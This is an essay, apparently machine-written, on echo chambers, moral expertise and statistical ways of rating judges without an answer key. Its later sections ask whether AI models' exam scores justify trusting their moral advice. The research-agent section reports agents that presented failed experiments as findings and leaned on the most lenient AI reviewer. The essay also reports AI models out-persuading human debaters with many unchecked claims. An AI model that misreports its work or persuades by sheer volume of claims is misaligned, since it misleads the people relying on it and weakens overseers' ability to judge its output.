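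Ruth could avoid this problem by ignoring confidence and following a colleague chosen at random. If her colleagues are right 60% of the time on average, this would double her accuracy if it is really 30%, but lower it if it is really 70%. Choosing at random therefore helps only people who are less accurate than their colleagues are on average, and Ruth can't tell from the agreement figures whether she is one of them.

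Choosing at random also can't remove an error that everybody shares. In a town where nearly everyone approved of slavery, a person who listened to all his neighbors equally would have approved of it too.

Nguyen adds that people may be unable to set aside their own judgment to this extent. He calls doing so a kind of egolessness and thinks the sacrifice may be too great. He hopes there is something between trusting oneself and trusting everyone, but does not say what.

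### Starting again

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen proposes a more drastic remedy for people raised in a manipulated echo chamber. He imagines a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to one. The teenager was right to trust them as a child, since children have to trust somebody. Now the teenager reads widely and checks whether unfamiliar sources seem reliable. But the parents have taught the teenager that outsiders are malicious, so every investigation reinforces the teenager's distrust of them. Careful thinking therefore makes someone in this position more mistaken.

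The teenager's problem is that the order in which they met the echo chamber and the wider world matters so much. Someone who met the wider world first would have found the echo chamber's claims ridiculous. Kelly defends the principle that what is reasonable to believe should depend on a person's total evidence, regardless of the order in which it arrived.

Nguyen's remedy, which he calls a "social epistemic reboot", is meant to undo the effect of the order in which the teenager learned things. The teenager would suspend all existing beliefs, including beliefs about whom to trust, and start learning again by giving everyone's word some provisional trust. Descartes also planned to discard everything he had learned in childhood, but he would accept only what was certain.

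He admits that this is partly a fantasy, but he thinks something like it happened to Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father raised Black to lead the movement. Black became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At college, almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to his Shabbat dinners. Stevenson was consistently kind, and Black slowly came to trust him. Black then left the movement and spent years learning about everything from Arabic literature to rap, with an attitude of general trust.

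This shows that people can escape from an echo chamber that somebody else built. It is weaker evidence about cognitive islands, because white nationalists also make factual claims about race, history and crime that a student can check in a library. Their moral views may have become less convincing once the claims behind them turned out to be false.

On an island, it matters whether a person has bad beliefs or bad judgment. Someone who has only inherited bad beliefs could suspend them and do better the second time, but someone who feels nothing when other people suffer would still have that defect and might well choose the same gurus again. Black seems to have been in the better position, because coming to trust Stevenson for his kindness required a moral ability that the movement had not destroyed.

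A trapped person also has no apparent reason to do something as disruptive as starting again, because everything she hears seems to fit what she already believes. People who have already found good advisers have no apparent reason either, and they could lose a great deal by starting again. Nguyen answers that an outsider first has to win the trapped person's trust, as Stevenson did, but he doesn't know how anyone could make this happen reliably.

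### Good groups that fit the definition

Carey and Ventham (2025) object in *There is no fresh air* that philosophers have defined echo chambers so broadly that nearly everyone belongs to many at once. They identify four features in the standard definitions: a social group through which information passes, a shared core belief, repetition that strengthens this belief, and, in Nguyen's version, the manipulation of trust. They then look for all four in groups that nobody worries about.

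A chemistry department is one example. Its members believe in the value of science and in certain basic facts of chemistry, and their daily work reinforces both beliefs. If a student began to reject them, the others might say that he had been watching silly videos online. A local LGBT group shares beliefs about equality and will distrust anyone who is hostile to those beliefs. Even the customers of a corner shop are an example. If a man came in and said that money isn't real, they would laugh about him at home, and this would strengthen their belief that money is real.

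Carey and Ventham conclude that echo chambers are often good and that people could not manage without them. For example, chemists who had to defend the scientific method before every experiment would never finish one. Jennifer Lackey had already argued that the structure of an echo chamber is neutral and that what matters is whether the beliefs inside it are true. Christopher Ranalli and Finlay Malcom, by contrast, think an echo chamber is always bad for its members because it prevents them from developing better reasons for their beliefs, even when those beliefs are true.

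The corner shop fits Nguyen's definition poorly. He requires a group to trust its members much more than outsiders because it has discredited the outsiders, and a few jokes about one eccentric hardly meet that standard. The shop's customers would also believe a stranger about almost anything except whether money is real. The LGBT group is a better counterexample, since Nguyen's remark about conversion therapy shows that he thinks it is reasonable to distrust people for their moral views.

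The objection is weaker against runaway echo chambers, because of Nguyen's third condition. Chemists may dismiss critics as unfairly as cults do, but a bad theory of explosives will still fail in the laboratory. Similarly, shopkeepers soon find out if their customers' money is worthless.

If morality really is an island, the LGBT group has no such check on its belief in equality. Its members rely on one another for moral advice, choose whom to listen to by their own moral views, and have nothing outside morality to show them that they were wrong. They meet all three of Nguyen's conditions, and so do the members of a white supremacist reading group. Lackey's answer is that the LGBT group's beliefs are true and the supremacists' are false. That seems right, but a supremacist would also say that his group has the true beliefs, using the same judgment that led him to join it.

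## Rating judges without an answer key

The LGBT group and the supremacists both use their own moral views to decide whom to listen to. An outsider could avoid this by putting the same questions to several judges and comparing their answers, without having any opinion on the questions himself. Statisticians and psychologists have developed such methods because many kinds of professional judgment, such as film reviews and magistrates' sentences, have no answer key, meaning an independent record of the correct answers. If these methods worked on cognitive islands, even a complete novice could use them to find experts there.

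### Consistency and discrimination

Hodgson's wine judges could have passed his test of consistency by giving every wine a silver medal. David Weiss and James Shanteau closed this loophole in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that experts must also discriminate, which means responding differently to different cases. Their measure, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio, is

CWS = variation between a judge's scores for different cases / variation between her scores for the same case.

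Suppose Clara scores three short stories out of ten, then scores them again a month later, when she has forgotten her first marks. She gives the first story 8 and 10, the second 5 and 7, and the third 2 and 4, so their averages are 9, 6 and 3. Statisticians measure variation as a mean square, which is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of differences that are free to vary. The mean square between stories is 2 × (3² + 0² + 3²) / 2 = 18. Each of her six scores is 1 point from that story's average, so the mean square within stories is 6 / 3 = 2. The ratio of the first to the second is 18 / 2 = 9.

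Dennis gives the same stories 5 and 7, 6 and 8, and 4 and 6. He is exactly as inconsistent as Clara, but his averages are only 6, 7 and 5, and his ratio is 1. His inconsistency alone would tend to produce differences this large between his averages.

Experimenters have checked the ratio on tasks where they knew the right answers. In one experiment, twelve experienced golfers putted toward a target from several distances. A golfer's ratio was high if the length of the putts varied a lot between starting points but little between putts from the same point. The calculation ignored where the target was, but the golfers' ranking by ratio still had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy, where 1 would mean the same order. Comparing each golfer with the group's average worked better, with a correlation of 0.89. For twenty students doing mental arithmetic, the ratio's correlation with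 accuracy was only 0.46.

The ratio did less well with pilots. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The ratios did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. This may be because experience doesn't improve this skill or because the ratio misses the improvement, and the ratios alone can't show which.

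A judge who has everything backwards can also get the same ratio as a good one. Suppose Edgar gives Clara's scores in reverse, with 2 and 4 for the first story and 8 and 10 for the third. His ratio is also 9, although he admires what she dislikes. A magistrate who always gave Black defendants long sentences and white defendants short ones would have a high ratio too. Weiss and Shanteau claim only that consistency and discrimination between cases are necessary for expertise. An outsider who treats a high ratio as evidence of expertise has to assume that the judge is responding to the right features of the cases.

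Using the ratio to test moral advisers would be awkward, because an adviser who hears the same dilemma twice will probably remember her first answer. A tester could disguise the dilemma by changing its details, but he would need moral judgment to decide which details make no moral difference.

### Competence inferred from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate the judges' accuracy and the correct answers together. As Dubois, Gros and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Measuring the expertise of workers for crowdsourcing applications*, a computer estimates the correct answer to each question from the judges' answers, then scores each judge against those estimates. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the judges who scored well, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

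Anthropologists have a similar method called cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published in 1986. An anthropologist who arrives in a village may not know which illnesses the villagers consider contagious, or which villagers know most about illness. If knowledgeable people tend to agree with one another and the others guess, the anthropologist can work out both from who agrees with whom.

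An example with three judges shows how they can be rated without an answer key. Anna, Boris and Carol answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Anna and Boris agree on 74% of the questions, Anna and Carol on 58%, and Boris and Carol on 56%.

Ruth, the school principal, had to know her own accuracy before she could calculate Omar's. With three judges, nobody's accuracy has to be known in advance. Let a judge's edge be twice her accuracy minus 1, so that it is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Rearranging the formula that Ruth used gives

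2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (one judge's edge) × (the other judge's edge).

The three rates of agreement therefore give three equations:

- Anna's edge × Boris's edge = 0.48
- Anna's edge × Carol's edge = 0.16
- Boris's edge × Carol's edge = 0.12

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Anna's edge, which is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. If her edge is 0.8, her accuracy is 0.9. Boris's edge is then 0.6 and Carol's is 0.2, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6.

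But −0.8 squared is also 0.64. If Anna's edge is −0.8, the three accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which fit the data just as well.

| Pair | Agreement if accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | Agreement if accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Boris | 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 | 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74 |
| Anna and Carol | 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 | 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58 |
| Boris and Carol | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 | 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56 |

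Each sum adds the share of questions that both judges get right to the share that both get wrong, and the mirror solution swaps the two. When all three judges give the same answer, they are right about 98% of the time if the higher accuracies are correct, and wrong about 98% of the time if the lower ones are. Asking more questions won't show which accuracies are correct, because the mirror solution reverses the answer key along with the judges' accuracies, which leaves every pattern of answers as likely as before.

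To choose between the two solutions, a novice only needs to know whether the group does better than chance. A few questions with known answers could show this. If both solutions seemed equally likely at first and Anna then got three such questions right, the odds would be 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, in favor of the higher accuracies. The novice would need to know much more to judge the answers himself. Without such questions, Dawid and Skene's method usually starts from the majority's answers, which amounts to assuming that the majority is mostly right.

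Dubois and colleagues report that Panos Ipeirotis and his collaborators tried adding known answers for 25%, 50% or 75% of the data and found no significant improvement. One would expect this if most of the workers already did better than chance, since the known answers would only confirm the method's assumption.

Doctors can use the same approach when nobody has an independent diagnosis. Weller and Mann (1997) applied it to elbow X-rays in *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*. The model assumes that a doctor is as good at recognizing healthy elbows as injured ones. In 1,200 simulated data sets, its estimates held up well even when that assumption was false.

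In practice, three judges are too few. Suppose Anna, Boris and Carol had answered only 100 questions, and Boris and Carol had by chance agreed on 53 instead of 56. The same calculation would put Anna's accuracy at 107%. More judges make the estimates steadier, but the extra calculation may still not be worthwhile. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a simple majority vote did better than Dawid and Skene's method for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good judges, because the more complicated method was fitting noise.

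Shared errors are a worse problem than small samples. Suppose that Anna is right 80% of the time, while Boris and Carol, who had the same teacher, always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. Anna will agree with each of them on 56% of the questions. The calculation will then give Boris and Carol accuracies of 100%, and Anna, the best of the three, 56%.

A fourth judge can expose this. David is right 75% of the time, and his errors are independent of everyone else's. He agrees with Boris on 55% of the questions and with Anna on 65%. If Boris were perfect, David's accuracy would have to be 55%. But if Anna's accuracy were 56%, she and David would then agree on only about 51% of the questions. No set of accuracies fits all of these figures, which suggests that some of the judges are making the same mistakes.

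No number of judges can expose a mistake that all of them share, though. *Odds Law* (2026), a preprint about combining the answers of many problem-solvers, shows how little extra judges may add when their errors are correlated. If every pair of n judges has a correlation of γ between their errors, the share of correct votes varies about as much as it would among n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred judges are equivalent by this measure to about five independent ones, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than five. On questions where each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

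### The most typical judge

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues proposed a much simpler calculation in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019). They average each judge's rates of agreement with the others, call the result decision similarity, and pick the judges who score highest. In the original example, Anna's decision similarity is (74% + 58%) / 2 = 66%, Boris's is 65% and Carol's is 57%. This ranks them correctly if the group does better than chance.

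For N judges with independent errors, the expected difference in similarity between any two of them is

(difference in their accuracy) × (N − 2) / (N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1),

where p̄ is the average accuracy of the remaining judges. If p̄ is above 0.5, the more accurate of the two judges will agree with the others more often. If it is below 0.5, the last factor is negative, and the less accurate one will. This is the mirror solution again. If the accuracies of Anna, Boris and Carol were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the similarities would be the same, and anyone who used them to choose a judge would choose Anna, the worst of the three.

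Kurvers and colleagues tested similarity on four sets of data for which they knew the correct answers.

| Judges | Questions | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | Whether each of 155 mammograms called for further examination | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | Whether each of 108 skin lesions was a melanoma | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | Whether each of 94 political or economic events would happen | 0.84 |
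| 99 members of the public | Which of two cities was larger, for 1,000 pairs | 0.84 |

They also chose judges by how closely they agreed with other judges on some of the questions, then checked how well those judges did on the rest. About 20 to 30 questions were enough to find people who performed well above average. Good judges agreed with one another, whereas poor judges were wrong in many different ways and so agreed with nobody. Groups of three similar judges also made better majority decisions than groups of dissimilar ones. In these data, the judges who disagreed with everyone were mostly just less accurate, which may explain the apparent conflict with the usual advice to seek out diverse opinions.

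Similarity can mislead even when the average judge is better than chance. In the example of the shared teacher, Boris and Carol each have a similarity of 78% and Anna has 56%, although the group's average accuracy is 67%. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that such cliques could defeat the method, but they found no sign of any in their data.

They found that similarity was correlated with accuracy only on "kind" cases, which most people get right, and not on "wicked" ones, which most people get wrong. This is a serious limitation for someone choosing an adviser, who may want help with exactly the questions that most people get wrong.

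In *Characterization of experts in crowdsourcing platforms*, Ben Rjab, Kharoune and colleagues (2016) rate online workers partly by how close their answers are to everyone else's. They acknowledge that this assumes most workers answer correctly. In simulations with 100 workers, they combined this with a measure of how definite each worker's answers were, and could separate all the experts from the ignorant workers. But the ignorant workers answered at random. The test would have been harder if they had shared the same mistaken beliefs.

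*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, still describes similarity as a useful stand-in for accuracy when better data are missing. It also notes that majority voting works only if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) tried to solve the wicked cases. One of its questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, probably because they knew that Philadelphia is a large, historically important city there.

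Prelec and colleagues also asked people to predict how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. RetailWire reports McCoy's figures for a group of MIT students, in which only about a third answered no, but the group had expected just 23% to do so. No was therefore the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it was correct. When people were asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, more said yes than predicted, so the method kept the majority's correct answer.

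To see why this might work in general, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. If it is not the capital, the actual share will be 60%. Fewer people than predicted will say yes, and more will say no, even though most still say yes.

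Weighting votes by confidence did not solve the problem, because people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right. This fits Koriat's earlier finding in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) that confidence in an answer depends more on how widely others share it than on whether it is correct. He also found that when most people were wrong, following the more confident of two people gave worse results than following the more accurate one.

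The researchers tried their method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though this difference could have been due to chance.

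The method selects an answer, not a person, but Prelec and colleagues show that people's predictions can also help identify those most likely to be right. These predictions help only if people have some idea of what others think. The economist Aurélien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if people just guess an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

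Somebody must also have given the right answer. This is almost certain in a large group answering a yes-or-no question, but not when many answers are possible. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that when the most common of 16 AI-generated answers was wrong, the correct answer was among them only 43% of the time.

Later results are mixed. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the method to questions that ask people to rank several options. In an experiment with online workers, it did better than standard voting rules, even when the workers made only a few predictions. But *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) concludes that it does worse than a majority vote at combining the answers of AI models. The method's success seems to depend on who is answering, so there is reason to be cautious about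 using it on a new kind of judge.

### Using the methods on an island

Prelec and colleagues say that their "surprisingly popular" method could settle questions no one can verify, including historical disputes and panel decisions about artistic merit. However, when they tested it on 20th-century art, they asked about market prices, which can be checked. Art professionals tended to guess too low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, and the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular method did better because it chose the higher price even when only about a quarter of the panel voted for it.

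This shows that the method can find a valuable painting when most of a panel has missed it. It would also find a good painting if recognizing merit works like recognizing a high price, so that the few who see it know they are in the minority. They may know this, but nobody can check, because there is no list of paintings that are certainly good.

The other methods face the same difficulty, because researchers can only confirm that a method finds good judges by testing it on questions with known answers. Kurvers and colleagues dropped eight forecasting questions because they had more than two possible answers or nobody could establish the correct one beyond dispute. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested predictions instead of facts, but they chose football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm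 elections, all of which soon had results. To use any of these methods on an island, people have to assume that judges there make similar kinds of errors to the judges in these tests.

This assumption is reasonable for some errors. People in every field misread questions, get tired or answer carelessly, and they are unlikely to do so on the same questions. These errors would also show up on an island, as inconsistency or scattered disagreement, so the methods should be able to identify a careless moral adviser or art critic.

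The assumption is much less safe for errors that people learn from one another. If a medical school taught its students to misread mammograms, biopsies would eventually reveal the mistake, but there is no such check on a school of art critics or moral philosophers that teaches a false principle. Its members would agree more closely as they learned the principle better.

An outsider might ask three astrologers, who have studied the same textbook for different lengths of time, hundreds of yes-or-no questions about which people are suited to each other. If the three pairs of astrologers agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of the answers, like Anna, Boris and Carol, the calculation gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. These figures probably measure how well each astrologer knows the textbook. The outsider could correctly identify the most learned astrologer and still get no useful advice about whom to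 marry. Anthropologists often want to measure knowledge of a shared doctrine, so cultural consensus theory aims only at answers that are "culturally correct".

The surprisingly popular method has trouble with doctrines too. Suppose 10% of a town's people believe slavery is wrong. They know how few they are and predict that 10% of the town will give that answer. Everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, so the answer is more than three times as popular as expected, and the method correctly selects it. Now suppose the 10% belong to a secretive sect and believe its leader is entitled to take other people's children. If the predictions are the same, the method will select the sect's answer as well.

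Prelec and colleagues' theory would not predict the second result, because it assumes that people know how opinion would divide if each answer were true. That is plausible for state capitals, since people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can easily see why others would say Philadelphia. It is much less plausible for morality, because nobody has compared how many people condemn an act in a world where it is wrong and in a world where it is right.

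Disagreement between experts may not be a sign of error. Political scientists often ask experts to rate things that nobody can measure directly. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) point out that these experts probably differ in how they interpret the rating scale as well as in how much they know. Two experts could have the same view of a country's elections, but one might rate them 2 out of 4 and the other 3. One moral adviser may likewise call a lie "seriously wrong" while another, who disapproves just as much, calls it "wrong". Comparing their answers would make one look less competent, although they differ only in how they use words.

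In some fields, an outsider may still know the one fact needed to reject the mirror solution. As Cholbi says, basic moral knowledge is widespread, so an outsider could ask advisers about cases where nearly everyone knows the answer, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. If they get these right, he has some reason to think that they do better than chance on harder questions, and that their agreement is a sign of competence.

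But the advisers must do better than chance on the kind of question he wants answered, and easy cases may not show whether they do. In one version of her example, Ruth judged ordinary complaints well but complaints about racism badly. Similarly, the leading citizens of a slaveholding town might have given excellent answers about theft, cruelty to children and broken promises. If an outsider had therefore ranked them by how far they agreed with one another about slavery, he would have put the town's only abolitionist last.

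## Whether tested AI skills support trust in untestable AI advice

The outsider in the slaveholding town checked the leading citizens on questions he could answer, then trusted them on one he couldn't. People who trust a chatbot's moral advice because it does well on exams may be doing much the same. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. The best score on the original version in July 2025 was about 5%.

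GPT-6 Astra is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write replies. Models that solve mathematics problems can also answer questions about whether to withdraw a dying man's treatment, whether people have free will, and how a government should prepare for the next fifty years. Nobody has verified answers to check these replies against. Events may eventually show whether the fifty-year plan was good, but too late to help the people who have to choose it.

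### Reasons to carry trust over

Mathematics and moral advice require some of the same abilities, such as keeping track of many conditions and noticing when two claims can't both be true. Mintz-Woo's weak moral experts, who work out what each moral theory implies, need these abilities more than they need good values. A model that rarely makes mistakes about what follows from a definition is probably also good at working out what a moral theory implies.

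Practical advice also depends on many questions that do have answers. The daughter who must decide about her unconscious father needs to know how often patients in his condition recover, what another month of treatment would be like, and who has the legal authority to refuse it. If a model has done well on tests of medicine and law, she has some reason to trust it on these points. That could help her a great deal, since people with good values often make bad decisions when they have the facts wrong.

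How much a model's tested skills should raise trust in its answer to the moral question depends on how strongly those skills correlate with moral judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is three standard deviations above the average adviser in mathematics. If mathematical skill has a correlation of 0.5 with moral judgment, the model's expected moral judgment is 1.5 standard deviations above average, or better than about 93% of advisers. If the correlation is 0.1, it is 0.3 standard deviations above average, or better than about 62%. On a cognitive island nobody can find out which correlation is right, because measuring it would require scores for moral judgment.

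### Where the training signal comes from

One reason to expect a low correlation is the way developers train models. For mathematics, they can give a model problems with known answers, have it try each one many times, and mark the attempts with a program. They then adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model can become better than its trainers because the program checks its answers against a key rather than the trainers' opinions.

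No program can grade advice about euthanasia in this way. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that models lag behind in fields where programs can't easily verify results, such as creative writing and experimental design. In these fields, developers rely largely on ratings by human experts or other models. Training on these ratings makes a model better at producing what the raters approve of. If the raters share a moral mistake, more training may only make the model repeat it more reliably.

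*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments. The ethicist considered cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She scored each possible response on four duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and then said which response was right. The program worked out a rule that fitted all her choices. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, a doctor who consulted it would get the answer that ethicist would have given, and somebody still had to choose the ethicist.

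Better reasoning can also change a model's moral advice without anyone knowing whether the advice has improved. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers gave the trolley problem to two OpenAI models a thousand times each. GPT-4o recommended turning the trolley 41.5% of the time and opposed it 30.7% of the time. o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, recommended turning it 99.2% of the time. It also recommended pushing the man off the footbridge 40.1% of the time, which GPT-4o never did. A utilitarian might see progress where a follower of Kant might see decline, and o1-mini's skill in mathematics gives neither a reason to change their mind.

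Outsiders can at least test whether a model is consistent, and this is easier than testing a person because they can reset a model by starting a new conversation. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports such a test from two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The test was to ask ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it gave arguments on both sides. The advice influenced people anyway. Passing the test wouldn't establish expertise either, since o1-mini is almost perfectly consistent on the side-track case, but a program that always answered yes would also pass.

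### Exams in morality

Researchers test models' moral judgment, but they score the answers against those of people whose own moral judgment nobody has tested. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral competence. In 75% of them, researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference, such as the opinions of online workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues doubt that a single correct answer exists where reasonable people disagree. Even if one does, a high score shows only that the model agrees with whoever supplied the reference answers.

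Nearly all the exams also used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one paper gave models raw information to sort through, and only three tested whether models could detect when a case lacked information they needed. The daughter has to pick out the relevant facts herself before she types her question. If she forgets to mention that her father once told her brother what he would want, a model with a perfect score on prepared cases may still give her bad advice.

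Julia Driver observed that seeming intelligent is a poor sign of moral expertise. This applies to AI systems too, because intelligence is what they most obviously display. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from health care that people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations depends partly on how intelligent they think it is. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants who had discussed moral dilemmas with an AI model credited it with superior logic and better knowledge of ethics, though they did not treat it as the final authority. By contrast, a participant who had discussed the dilemmas with other people said that everyone was equally informed about morality.

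Intelligence still has some value in an adviser despite Driver's point, because a stupid adviser will overlook things. But a clever adviser with bad values will find better arguments for those values.

### What readers' ratings measure

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, without saying which were which. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. However, undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style.

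Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which could explain some but not all of its advantage. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings, given how difficult The Ethicist's questions are.

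Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also compared Appiah with GPT-4 in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release and gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. When participants chose between two unlabeled pieces of advice, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. Participating academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of these experts made such choices, so the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance.

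In a second experiment with 642 people, one group read only the dilemmas and preferred to ask an AI system in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers with their sources labeled and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the answers without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time. The first group's figure is hard to compare with the others, because choosing whom to ask is different from choosing which answer is more useful. But the second and third groups judged identical texts, so knowing the source lowered the AI's share by about 7 percentage points.

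When a rater doesn't already know the answer, her rating mostly reflects how convincing she found the advice. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that participants judged the substance and the writing together. The experts' ratings are better evidence, but only for someone who already accepts that academics and clergy are good judges of moral advice.

The ratings are still some evidence of the advice's quality, because most people have some moral judgment. If GPT-4 had recommended cruelty to half the readers of The Ethicist, participants would have noticed. But they might miss rarer and subtler failures. A model that gave slightly better advice than Appiah on nineteen dilemmas, and terrible but beautifully written advice on the twentieth, would do very well in these experiments.

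### Winning an argument at 294 words a reply

AI models are now very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on which topics to use and had researched them for about eight hours each. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

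The models seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An unrestricted model made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one.

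Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners hardly noticed the inaccurate claims, whose share had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would be of little help to the daughter, because she has to decide today.

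In Challenger, the student took Scott to be the greater expert because Scott's arguments kept changing his mind. A user who keeps losing arguments to a model has much less reason to conclude that the model is the greater expert, because a model can persuade people of a position it was merely told to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues showed this in experiments where they told models which side to argue. Because they assigned the sides, their experiments don't show that chatbots usually argue for falsehoods.

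### Good engineering and bad research

Research is a useful test of whether a model's more checkable skills carry over to less checkable ones, because it combines engineering, where a program either runs or crashes, with judgments about which ideas are worth pursuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI and gave each to an agent, a model that can run programs and use the web by itself. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

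The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their research was much worse. They started with sensible ideas, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. They then presented the failures as findings. The two reviewers gave the work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

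The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. These reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave too much weight to one reviewer that was more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, but more capable models have appeared since. Even so, these cases show how the inference from tested skills to untested ones can fail. Someone without the reviewers' knowledge would have seen a long technical paper with working code, and might reasonably have concluded that its author also understood the results.

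### Debate before a less able judge

A person who can't find the flaws in an AI system's advice might get a second system to point them out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a less able judge decides between them. The method depends on flaws being easier to recognize than to find.

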